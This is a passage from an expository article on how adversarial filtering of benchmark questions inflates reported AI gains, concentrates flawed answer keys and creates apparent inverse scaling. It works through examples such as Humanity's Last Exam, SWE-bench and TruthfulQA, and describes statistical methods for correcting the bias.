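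Running the filter models many times on the public exam would show how much of their 2.7% to 8.0% scores was luck. Much of it may have been, since Rinberg and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 on exam questions it had already solved and it failed most of them. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the exam to test a method that picks the best of many sampled answers to each question. If researchers kept such samples for o1 and the other filter models, along with the original screening results, they could separate luck from the allowance for multiple-choice questions.

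The private questions would help detect contamination, because a model that had memorised public answers should do worse on the private set, provided that the two sets are equally hard. As of August 2025, Scale AI had reported no scores on the private set. A second private set, from people who contributed after the launch, is meant for future tests. But neither set can measure the filter's effect if its questions were kept only when the same panel of models failed them, because the filter would then shift the public and private scores equally.

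The organisers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with new questions. If they screen those questions with current models, the rise in scores from those models to the next generation will again need correcting. That correction would be much easier if they published each screening panel's fresh scores alongside those of a few similarly strong models that weren't used for screening.

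## Does filtering collect questions with wrong answer keys?

The calculations so far assume that every item has a correct answer key, but some items in real benchmarks don't. A post by the Stanford AI Lab sorts the flaws into three kinds, all of which can cause a good answer to be marked wrong: wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions whose key accepts only one of several reasonable answers, and graders that reject a correct answer, such as "$4.00" when the key has "4".

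Adversarial filtering keeps questions that models fail, so it keeps most questions with wrong answer keys. A model that knows the right answer fails such a question because its answer doesn't match the key, and one that doesn't know usually gives some other wrong answer, which doesn't match either.

Suppose a share e of the item pool is flawed and models always fail those items. Let μ now stand for the filter model's score on the sound items only. All the flawed items survive the filter, together with the sound items that the model fails, which make up (1 − e)(1 − μ) of the pool. So

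flawed share after filtering = e ÷ (e + (1 − e)(1 − μ))

If 3% of a 1,000-item pool is flawed, 30 items are flawed and 970 are sound. A filter model that solves 70% of the sound items fails the other 291. If filtering keeps those 291 and all 30 flawed items, the flawed items make up 9% of the 321 that remain. A stronger filter model leaves fewer sound items, so the same 30 flawed items make up a larger share.

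| Filter model's score on sound items | Sound items kept | Flawed items kept | Flawed share | Highest honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 970 | 30 | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 291 | 30 | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% | 76% |
| 97% | 29 | 30 | 51% | 49% |

### A cap on later scores

Flawed items counteract the inflation of early gains by making every gain smaller, because no model can improve on them. When 24% of the items are flawed, a ten-point improvement on the sound items raises the overall score by only 7.6 points.

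Few people would notice this early on. In the running example, the 35 points that appear without any progress would shrink to about 32. Later, the curve flattens as models approach 76%. Someone who doesn't know about the flawed items will conclude that progress has stalled, or that the last quarter of the benchmark tests something models can't do.

Flawed items can also hide differences between strong models. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is so easy for current models that flaws account for many of their remaining failures. In a comparison reported by the Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest GSM8K score before researchers revised the faulty questions and the second-highest afterwards.

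### How many wrong labels survive a filter?

The best measurements come from photographs, because people have relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) removed the images for which published classifiers gave the original label, then counted the wrong labels among the rest. Filtering with a single ResNet-50 left about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. For 1,892 images, none of 66 classifiers gave the original label, and 61% of those that the relabellers could decide on had a wrong label.

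The simple formula overstates the first of these results. If every mislabelled image had survived ResNet-50, about 44% of the remaining images would have been mislabelled. Guo's version of the formula allows for flawed items that drop out:

flawed share after filtering = e × c ÷ f

c is the share of flawed items that survive filtering, and f is the share of all items that do. Guo's figures imply that about 60% of the mislabelled images survived ResNet-50, presumably because the classifier sometimes made the same mistake as the original labeller. Only about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones did, so most of the remaining images were mislabelled.

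For exam questions with exact short answers, c is probably closer to 1, since a model would have to give the same wrong answer as the key. A model is more likely to match a wrong key by chance on multiple-choice questions.

People who clean datasets use a similar method to find wrong labels, checking the ones that classifiers have the lowest confidence in. Guo also tried this, ranking the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label. When Guo took as many of the lowest-ranked images as there were images that all 66 classifiers failed on, 58% had wrong labels. A strict filter is about as good at finding errors as a method designed to find them, but the benchmark builder keeps those errors in the benchmark.

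Human checking can remove the wrong answers that filtering collects. After filtering ImageNet-A, its builders had people select clear photographs of single objects. Guo had one annotator label 200 of these without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide on, 10% had a wrong label, no more than in ImageNet itself, though the 60 undecided images make this uncertain. Guo also examined AdVQA, a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models. Annotators disputed 10.5% of its official answers, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set of the same kind, perhaps because the builders had removed invalid questions. Checking a research-level physics answer can take hours, however, while checking whether a photograph shows a dragonfly takes seconds.

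### Disagreement and difficulty

The formula predicts that stronger filter models leave a larger share of flawed items. The experiment by Phang and colleagues with 18 filter models fits this prediction. MNLI and SNLI include the labels that five workers gave each test item, and an item was included only if at least three of them agreed. In both datasets, workers had agreed less about the items that survived filtering by stronger models. Agreement was high for the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. The number of surviving items did not fall steadily as the filter models got stronger, so smaller sets alone don't explain the trend.

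But low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues say that such items could also be ambiguous, or just difficult enough that a careless person gets them wrong. People can have good reasons to disagree about what a sentence implies, and a test could ask models to predict how opinion divides. Phang and colleagues object to ordinary accuracy scoring because it treats the majority label as the only right answer.

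Guo's relabelled photographs let us separate these explanations, at least for images. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could fail by naming a different one. Only 11% were what a benchmark builder hopes to find, correctly labelled pictures of one kind of object that no classifier recognised.

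A somewhat looser filter collected hard, correctly labelled images along with the errors. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and picked out 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Another 36 classifiers averaged just 44% accuracy on them.

### The answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had a strict filter and questions that few people can check. Its reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

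The organisers replied with lower estimates. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions across the whole exam, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rises to 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count against a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% could therefore come from different standards for what counts as an error. Some of the disagreement may also come from reviewers' mistakes, because even specialists get these questions wrong.

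Physicists found similar problems while choosing questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models check each other's reasoning. They started with 228 questions in physics and neighbouring fields and kept the 99 that were text-only, had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning. The exam's answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of those 99.

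This estimate is useful because the physicists chose the questions by format and content, without regard to whether models had failed them. But it leaves out ambiguous questions. For example, the answer to one question about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of load cycles, and both one million and ten million are standard choices. Of the 90 questions meant for the main study, Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 for faults like this and corrected the key for 14 of the rest, so about 28% had some flaw.

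The largest check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that were revised or left uncertain are not necessarily all faulty, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that nobody on the team could tell whether the question was sound.

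Their test results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and 10 points on all text-only questions, which implies that they had changed about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. However, models helped propose and check the repairs, so some corrected keys may have moved towards answers that models tend to give.

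The models had scored between 8% and 20% on these questions before the corrections. Models can therefore sometimes get credit for flawed questions and score above the cap shown in the table above. Even so, if a quarter of the exam's questions were impossible to get right as marked, Claude Fable 5.1's 65% with tools would mean it had answered 87% of the sound questions correctly.

An ordinary rate of human error could have produced this many flawed questions. About 19% of the logged attempts got past the models. If every flawed attempt was among them, an error rate of about 4% across all attempts would have risen to about 20% after the filter. This calculation is simplified, because contributors revised their questions and the later expert review presumably removed some of the flawed ones.

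### When auditors check only the failures

In 2024, experienced engineers screened 1,699 candidate programming tasks for faults, with three reviewers for each, to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The builders didn't select tasks by model failure. When scores levelled off around 80%, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

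The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original programmer's in some detail. One test called a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose o3's failures for review, as an adversarial filter would, and this concentrated the flawed tasks. A "hard" version of the benchmark built from those failures would have consisted mostly of flawed tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, though the true rate may be somewhat higher because flawed tasks that o3 solved never reached the reviewers.

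Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also audited only failures. They had physicists review the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, then excluded the flawed ones. This cut the set from 202 questions to 116 and raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model solved about 96 questions before the audit and 91 after it, so the score rose only because there were fewer questions.

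Removing only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed will raise its score even if the reviewers are too strict. Nobody checked the questions it got "right", so those where it matched a wrong key stayed in. Its corrected score is therefore probably a little too high, though the direction of the change is believable. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures didn't determine which questions the physicists reviewed, also gained 29 and 24 points.

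### Scores above the cap

If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 has scored 95.5%, so it passed at least 59 of them, most likely because it was exposed to the answers.

OpenAI found direct signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't mention, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. These findings also make Mythos 5's 95.5% score weaker evidence of its general programming ability.

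However, a score above the cap doesn't prove memorisation. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. That suggests a cap of about 70%, but the best model had scored 80.3%.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests could pass an incomplete fix. The human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and for 9.4% of all tasks their most common complaint was lax tests. Counting only the other flaws raises the cap to about 75%. The remaining five points could come from memorised solutions, or from models correctly guessing what an incomplete description left out. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor would have to check which broken tasks the model solved and how.

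## Can a filter make larger models look worse than smaller ones?

Researchers also use benchmarks to compare models of different sizes, usually from the same family. Larger models normally score higher. When scores fall as models grow, researchers call it inverse scaling. Some of the best-known examples come from questions or tasks that people chose because large models failed them.

A filter alone can make scores fall as models get larger. Suppose three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on the item pool, and the largest is the filter. If it is very consistent (ρ = 0.9), it scores 7% when rerun on the items it failed. The formula for outside models gives the other two models' scores.

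| Model | Score on the pool | Kept items, φ = 0.5 for all | Kept items, φ = 0.3 for the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| Medium | 60% | 23% | 23% |
| Large (the filter model) | 70% | 7% | 7% |
| A later, larger model | 80% | 49% | 49% |

If the smaller models agree equally with the filter model, only the filter model's score breaks the pattern. If agreement grows with size, scores fall steadily from 27% to 7%, even though each model is better than the one before. Either way, the next model appears to reverse the trend. To find out whether a falling trend is real, researchers need to test the models on items chosen without using those models' results.

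### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, answered that you smash a mirror. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues wrote questions, tried them on the largest GPT-3 several times, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more questions without testing them on the model. The table gives average truthfulness scores out of 100. The filtered column is calculated from the other two, which Lin and colleagues report.

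| GPT-3 size (parameters) | All questions | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 33.0 | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 30.9 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| 175 billion | 20.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 |

The filter accounts for the last step of the decline. The largest model scores seven points below the next largest on the filtered questions, but almost three points above it on the unfiltered ones. That lead is about ten questions and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a further fall on the unfiltered questions.

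Most of the handicap seems specific to the combination of model and prompt that Lin and colleagues used for filtering. With that prompt, the largest model scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. With five other prompts, the same model lost two to eight points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model lost four.

The filter doesn't explain the rest of the decline. The smallest GPT-3 still beats the largest by more than nine points on the unfiltered questions. GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models with different training data, wasn't used for filtering, and its score on those questions falls from 38.4 to 28.7 as size increases. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that the filter naturally lowers the largest GPT-3's score, but that scores also fall with size in other families.

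Lin and colleagues also changed a few words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on these versions, so odd phrasing probably wasn't the main problem. But the changed questions don't test the effect of selection, because they no longer involve common misconceptions.

The unfiltered questions are also an imperfect test, because their writers had just learned what kinds of questions the largest GPT-3 got wrong. A better test would turn every misconception on an existing list into a question, without trying any of the questions on a model first.

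The smallest GPT-3 also scored as more truthful than the largest partly because its answers were less informative. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "I have no comment" gets full marks. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 14.2% for the smallest model and 18.2% for the largest.

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose scores on a multiple-choice version of the test rose again at the largest sizes. Anthropic's larger models did better only with extra training that encouraged helpful and honest answers. Without it, they still did worse than smaller ones, which supports the original explanation that models learn falsehoods by imitating human text. *WebGPT* (2021) also found that, among versions of GPT-3 that could search the web, larger ones more often gave answers that were both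 true and informative.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It selected whole tasks for their trend across several models, whereas TruthfulQA selected questions using one model. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them.

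The organisers knew that entrants might pick examples that suited the quirks of GPT-3, so they also tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Most winning tasks showed inverse scaling in most model families. But these results also influenced which tasks won, so the private models became part of the selection.

PaLM, a Google model family, provides a cleaner test because it was not used in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran four sizes of PaLM on the 11 winning tasks. The largest had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six were U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then rose with model size, and one showed rising scores throughout. The table shows six of the tasks.

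| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect: was a bet wise, whatever its outcome? | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Sig Figs: round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| NeQA: answer a question containing "not" | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Memo Trap: end a famous quotation differently | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
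| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

Because of regression to the mean, tasks chosen for steep declines should show weaker declines on new models. This may have contributed to the result for Repetitive Algebra, where the trend was already mixed among the contest's models. But on the other ten winning tasks, PaLM also did worse at 8 or 62 billion parameters than at 1 billion. If luck had produced the original declines, they should mostly have disappeared on a new model family. The drop on Hindsight Neglect from 46.7% to 20.0% is far too large to be due to chance on 315 examples.

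McKenzie and colleagues explain many of the declines by a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. In one NeQA question, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format and answers at random. A larger one identifies a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it chooses wrongly and scores below chance. Still larger models might account for the "not", and scores would start to improve.

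This explains scores well below 50% on two-option questions, which chance can't produce across hundreds of examples. Wei and colleagues call the idea speculative and didn't test it directly, but their prompting experiments fit it. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned all four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped trends. When the example also showed the reasoning, the largest PaLM model's score on NeQA rose from 40% to 89%.

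Selection could still help explain why the upturns appeared so soon after the contest. A task on which the largest available models had already recovered would have been a weak entry, so the contest favoured tasks on which scores were lowest near or beyond the size of the largest models tested. The next large model was then likely to do better on some of them. This effect does not depend on chance variation in the scores. It is also compatible with the distractor explanation, because the distractor explains why scores fall and recover, while selection affects which part of that curve the contest's models covered.

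The term "U-shaped" also overstates the recovery. The largest PaLM beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. GPT-4 later did well on several winning tasks, but it scored below every version of GPT-3 on Memo Trap.

The contest shows that inverse scaling exists, but it can't show how common it is, because people submitted tasks for having that trend. BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks from many researchers, is a better guide because its organisers didn't ask for inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that 12 of its tasks showed the effect.

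Researchers could test the distractor explanation by listing tasks with an obvious distractor, predicting the trend for each and publishing every result. More recent work has often kept selecting tasks that show the effect. For example, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) deliberately builds tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. This is a good way to find failures but not to estimate how often they happen.

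### Sorting questions by which models fail them

The same problem can arise when researchers analyse an ordinary benchmark. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 questions from five existing tests and picked out 115 on which small models beat large ones, by an average of 28.4 points. All 115 gaps favour the small models because Hakim selected only questions with such gaps, yet Hakim treats this consistency as a sign of a systematic effect.

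Hakim attributes the gap to large models writing too much. To test this, Hakim gave seven models the 115 questions again and asked for brief answers. The large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, which reduced the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8.

Regression to the mean predicts changes in the same directions, because Hakim had chosen questions that large models did unusually badly on and small models did unusually well on. The comparison run with the original prompt doesn't rule this out, because Hakim had set the models to give repeatable answers. That run would largely reproduce the results used to choose the questions.

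Brevity may still have helped. The gap didn't shrink on the reading-comprehension questions, where regression should have reduced it too, so something besides regression probably affected the results. It would be fairer to request brief answers to all 1,485 questions, or to choose the 115 using one set of models and test brevity on another.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied tests on which scores stay flat as models grow, then rise suddenly past a threshold. They grouped questions by difficulty, which they measured by how much probability models below the threshold gave to the correct answer. On the hardest groups, scores first fell with size and later rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then rose again. Below the threshold, these trends offset each other, so overall scores stayed flat.

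A benchmark builder who kept only the hard questions would therefore see scores fall with model size over part of the range, even though scores on the full test were flat. But the same models were used to sort the questions and to plot the first part of each curve. If the smallest of these models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, the stronger preferences of the larger ones would largely determine which questions counted as hard. Scores on those questions would then fall as model size increased, partly because of the sorting.

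This doesn't readily explain why scores on the easy questions fell before the threshold. One hard question, which asks where heat "doesn't flow", also has a plausible distractor. The small models gave more probability to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't" than to the correct one. Sorting the questions with one group of small models and plotting the scores of another would show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

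### BIG-Bench Hard and the choice of whole tasks

BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 subset of BIG-Bench, compares models with people rather than with smaller models. By then, the best models already beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-Bench tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), BIG-Bench Hard's builders dropped tasks with too few examples, unsuitable formats or no human scores, and kept only the 23 remaining tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average rater.

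The builders then tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples that reason step by step. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) reports that PaLM then beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, on 17.

Luck matters less when builders select whole tasks instead of single items. Each task has about 200 to 250 questions, so chance typically moves a model's score on it by only about three points. If the models narrowly missed the human average on a few tasks, they might beat it in a rerun with the original prompts. The human averages could also contain some luck, since the rule favours tasks on which the raters happened to do well. Neither effect is likely to account for 17 tasks.

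But averaging over many questions doesn't remove a weakness they all share. The rule kept tasks that models did badly on when answering directly, and these may be the tasks where writing out the steps helps most. The builders had removed the tasks where direct answers already worked well, and on those the new prompts might have added little or even done harm. The counts of 10 and 17 are therefore good evidence that the new prompts helped on these tasks, but poor evidence of how much they help in general. Running both kinds of prompt on every suitable BIG-Bench task, including those where models had already beaten people, would measure the general effect.

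Selection doesn't explain why the improvement varied so much between kinds of task. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex gained mostly on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, and improved little or got worse on natural-language tasks. Luck in the original scores should have helped on both. Schaeffer and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in the examples with deliberately invalid steps, and Codex improved almost as much. The gain was real, but the logic of the examples wasn't the main reason for it.

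By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced all 23 of its tasks with harder ones. They revised or replaced each new task until two Google models both scored below 70% on it. When one of these models solved long logical expressions by turning them into Python code, the researchers replaced some of the terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

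Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing these two models with others may not be fair. The filter didn't give every outside model an advantage, though. On their main measure, which heavily penalises very low scores on any task, Google's reasoning model scored 20.2%, well above GPT-4o at 6.0% and DeepSeek-R1 at 6.8%, while o3-mini scored 44.8%. Larger models also still scored higher within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models scored 3.4%, 4.5% and 4.9%. Kazemi and colleagues expect the unfairness to end when Google releases newer versions of the two models, but those versions could inherit a small part of the handicap.

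## How can a reported gain be corrected?

The winner's curse is the overstatement that results when someone selects the largest of several noisy estimates and reports it at face value. For example, when companies bid for the right to drill for oil in the same place, the one with the highest estimate of how much oil is there usually wins. Its estimate is probably the highest partly because it is an overestimate, so the winner tends to pay too much.

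Adversarial filtering selects in the other direction. It keeps the filter model's lowest results, which understate what the model can do.

*Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* works out both errors for clinical trials that start with several treatments and continue with the one that looks best. Before anyone selects, each treatment's measured effect is right on average. If it is too high on average when the researchers keep the treatment, it must be too low when they drop it:

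error when dropped = −(error when kept) × P(kept) ÷ P(dropped)

The same balance holds in the running example, where the filter model F scores 70% on a pool of 1,000 items and the builder keeps the 300 it fails. F's recorded score on the 700 discarded items is 100%, but it would score 88% on a retest, so the record is 12 points too high. On the 300 kept items, the record should be 12 × 700 ÷ 300 = 28 points too low. This matches F's scores on those items, which are 0% on record and 28% on a retest.

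A correction in either direction has to estimate the true value given that the selection took place. The accuracy of that estimate depends mostly on what data the evaluator has.

### Running the filter model again

In the example, the newer model N scores 75% on the pool and 42% on the kept items. An evaluator who still has access to F can run it again on the kept items and subtract its new score, 28%, from N's 42% instead of subtracting zero. The gain then falls from 42 points to 14.

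Results from the filtering run can't replace the new results. Geneticists have the same problem when they scan the genome for variants linked to a disease and report only the strongest links. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009) point out in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* that the selected data alone can't give an unbiased estimate of a link's strength, but a replication study can, because it measures the same link in new people. They also derive an unbiased estimate that uses both studies and is more precise than the replication alone. A benchmark builder who ran F only once during filtering can't improve on the rerun this way, because F's first result is zero on every kept item.

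The rerun's score also varies by chance. With the Beta distribution used earlier for F's success rates, one rerun on the 300 items would typically differ from F's long-run average by about two points, and the average of ten reruns by about 0.6. N's score should also be averaged over several runs. Both models should run with the same prompt, tools, time limit and grader, because the effect of any difference in these would be included in the 14 points.

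### Subtracting an equally strong outsider

A rerun doesn't remove the effect of weaknesses specific to F. The evaluator can remove it by subtracting the score of an outside model that is as strong as F on the pool. That model scores 35%, which leaves a gain of 7 points. Because the 35 points already include the 28 points of luck, the evaluator should subtract only one of the two scores.

The 7 points are still on the stretched scale of the kept items. For a model about as strong as F, and with φ held fixed, dividing by a scale factor gives an approximate pool gain:

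pool gain ≈ corrected gain ÷ (1 + φ(2μ − 1) ÷ (2(1 − μ)))

With μ = 70% and φ = 0.5, the divisor is 1.33 and the result is 5.2 points, compared with a true pool gain of 5 points in the example.

Finding an outsider as strong as F is the hard part in practice. If the builder hasn't published results for the whole pool, the evaluator has to match models on a similar unfiltered test, and the match will be imperfect. An outsider that is two points weaker than F on the pool will score nearly three points too low on the kept items, which makes N's gain look too large by the same amount. Using several outside models is safer. The evaluator can plot their scores on the filtered test against their scores on the unfiltered one, fit a line, and read off the score that an outsider of F's strength would get.

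The outsider should also resemble F about as much as N does. Suppose N comes from F's developer and has a φ of 0.6 with F instead of 0.5. N then scores 35% on the kept items, the same as the unrelated outsider, so the correction would reduce its gain to zero even though N is five points better on the pool. An outsider that also had a φ of 0.6 with F but was only as strong as F would score 28%, and subtracting that score would again give a gain of 7 points.

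### Using several attempts at each item

Some builders run the filter model several times on each item and keep the logs. Suppose F had four attempts at each of the 1,000 items, and the builder kept the items it solved at most once. A beta-binomial model, which combines a Beta distribution of success rates with a count of successes, then gives the expected result of a new attempt. For an item that F solved s times in k attempts, it is

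expected score = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + k)

With a = 0.467 and b = 0.2, as before, the results are:

| F's four attempts | Items | Recorded score | Expected score on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 156 | 0% | 10% |
| Solved once | 91 | 25% | 31% |
| All kept items | 247 | 9% | 18% |

F's record on the kept items is 9%, but it should score 18% on the next run. Without a correction, that 9-point difference would look like a gain. The model moves the estimate for each item part of the way from that item's record towards the pool average of 70%. If F later gets more attempts at the same items, the evaluator can add the results to s and k and use the same formula.

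The evaluator needs a and b, which are easy to estimate from the logs of the whole pool. If only the logs of the kept items survive, they still contain a clue, because the model also predicts how many items F will solve once for each item it never solves:

items solved once ÷ items never solved = 4a ÷ (b + 3)

Here the ratio is 91 ÷ 156, or 0.58. Combining it with a pool score of 70% recovers a = 0.467 and b = 0.2. Without the pool score, many pairs of a and b fit the ratio equally well, but they all put F's next score on the kept items between about 13% and 18%. So if the Beta distribution is roughly the right shape, a log of the kept items is enough to tell that the recorded 9% is too low.

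Geneticists, who typically report a variant only if its measured effect is beyond a strict cutoff, have developed a different method. The conditional likelihood method asks which true effect would best explain the measured one, given that the measurement passed the cutoff. In the form used by *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes*, the likelihood of a true effect β is

L(β) = f((x − β) ÷ s) ÷ (s × [Φ(β ÷ s − c) + Φ(−β ÷ s − c)])

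The measured effect is x, its standard error (the typical size of its noise) is s, and the cutoff, in standard errors, is c. The function f gives the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ gives the area under the curve to the left of that point. The numerator measures how well a true effect of β would explain x if there had been no selection. The square bracket is the chance that a variant with true effect β passes the cutoff in either direction. The corrected estimate is the β with the highest likelihood.

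Suppose the cutoff is 2 standard errors. An estimate of 2.5 standard errors shrinks to about 1, because small true effects rarely pass the cutoff and those that do usually land just beyond it. An estimate of 4 shrinks only to 3.9, because an effect that large almost always passes.

Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, trace the history of the conditional likelihood method and test it. Zöllner and Pritchard's 2007 version removed most of the bias, even in small studies, but left estimates slightly too low. In 2008, Zhong and Prentice averaged the corrected and uncorrected estimates, which left almost no bias except in very small studies, though the results were often noisier. Forde and colleagues split the data for three traits in half and used each half in turn to check the other. In five of the six comparisons,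 at least one conditional likelihood method had a larger error than the raw estimates. The method corrected too much, especially close to the cutoff.

For benchmark items, the overcorrection can be absurd. Take an item that F solved once in four attempts, where one success was the most the builder allowed. If F's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing one success and not zero is

4p ÷ (1 + 3p)

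This chance is highest at p = 1, so the method would estimate that F always solves an item it failed three times out of four. If an item was kept only when F failed every attempt, the same calculation gives a chance of 1 for every value of p, so the method can't estimate p.

The beta-binomial model avoids both problems by using the other items to estimate which success rates are plausible. Forde and colleagues found the same advantage in genetics, where the best methods used all the variants together, including those that had missed the cutoff. One of these methods was a bootstrap, which adds artificial noise to the estimates, ranks them again and measures how much the top ones now overstate their starting values. The bootstrap cut the average squared error by about 40% on the four data sets with many independent signals.

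Their software package, MRCIEU's *winnerscurse*, also includes a likelihood formula for combining a selected first estimate with a fresh second one. A builder who kept only a summary of F's filtering attempts could adapt this formula, but the beta-binomial formula is simpler for anyone with the full logs.

### When there is only a headline score

Readers of a model announcement usually know only N's score and roughly how strong F was. They can still estimate what an equally strong outsider would score by calculating μ(1 − φ) for a range of values of φ.

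| F's score on the pool | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| 70% | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| 90% | 63% | 45% | 27% |

If F scores 70% on the pool and N scores 42% on the kept items, subtracting the middle row gives a corrected gain of −7, 7 or 21 points. N could then be from 6 points worse than F to almost 13 points better on the pool. So even a jump from 0% to 42% on the kept items may not show that N is the better model.

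But a φ of 0.3 or 0.7 would be unusual for leading models of similar strength. Chen measured averages from 0.38 to 0.53, which narrow the corrected gain to between −1 and 9 points. These figures are for a filter of one model making a single attempt, and would be much too high for a panel like the one behind Humanity's Last Exam.

The upper limit doesn't depend on φ. N solved 126 of the 300 items that F failed. F solved all 700 discarded items, so N can't have beaten it on those. N's lead over F's filtering run is therefore at most 126 items out of 1,000, or 12.6 points. When the filter model scores zero on the kept items, a reader can get this limit by multiplying the headline score by the share of the pool that the builder kept. I expect few announcements to mention that share, but builders often publish it in the paper that introduces the benchmark.

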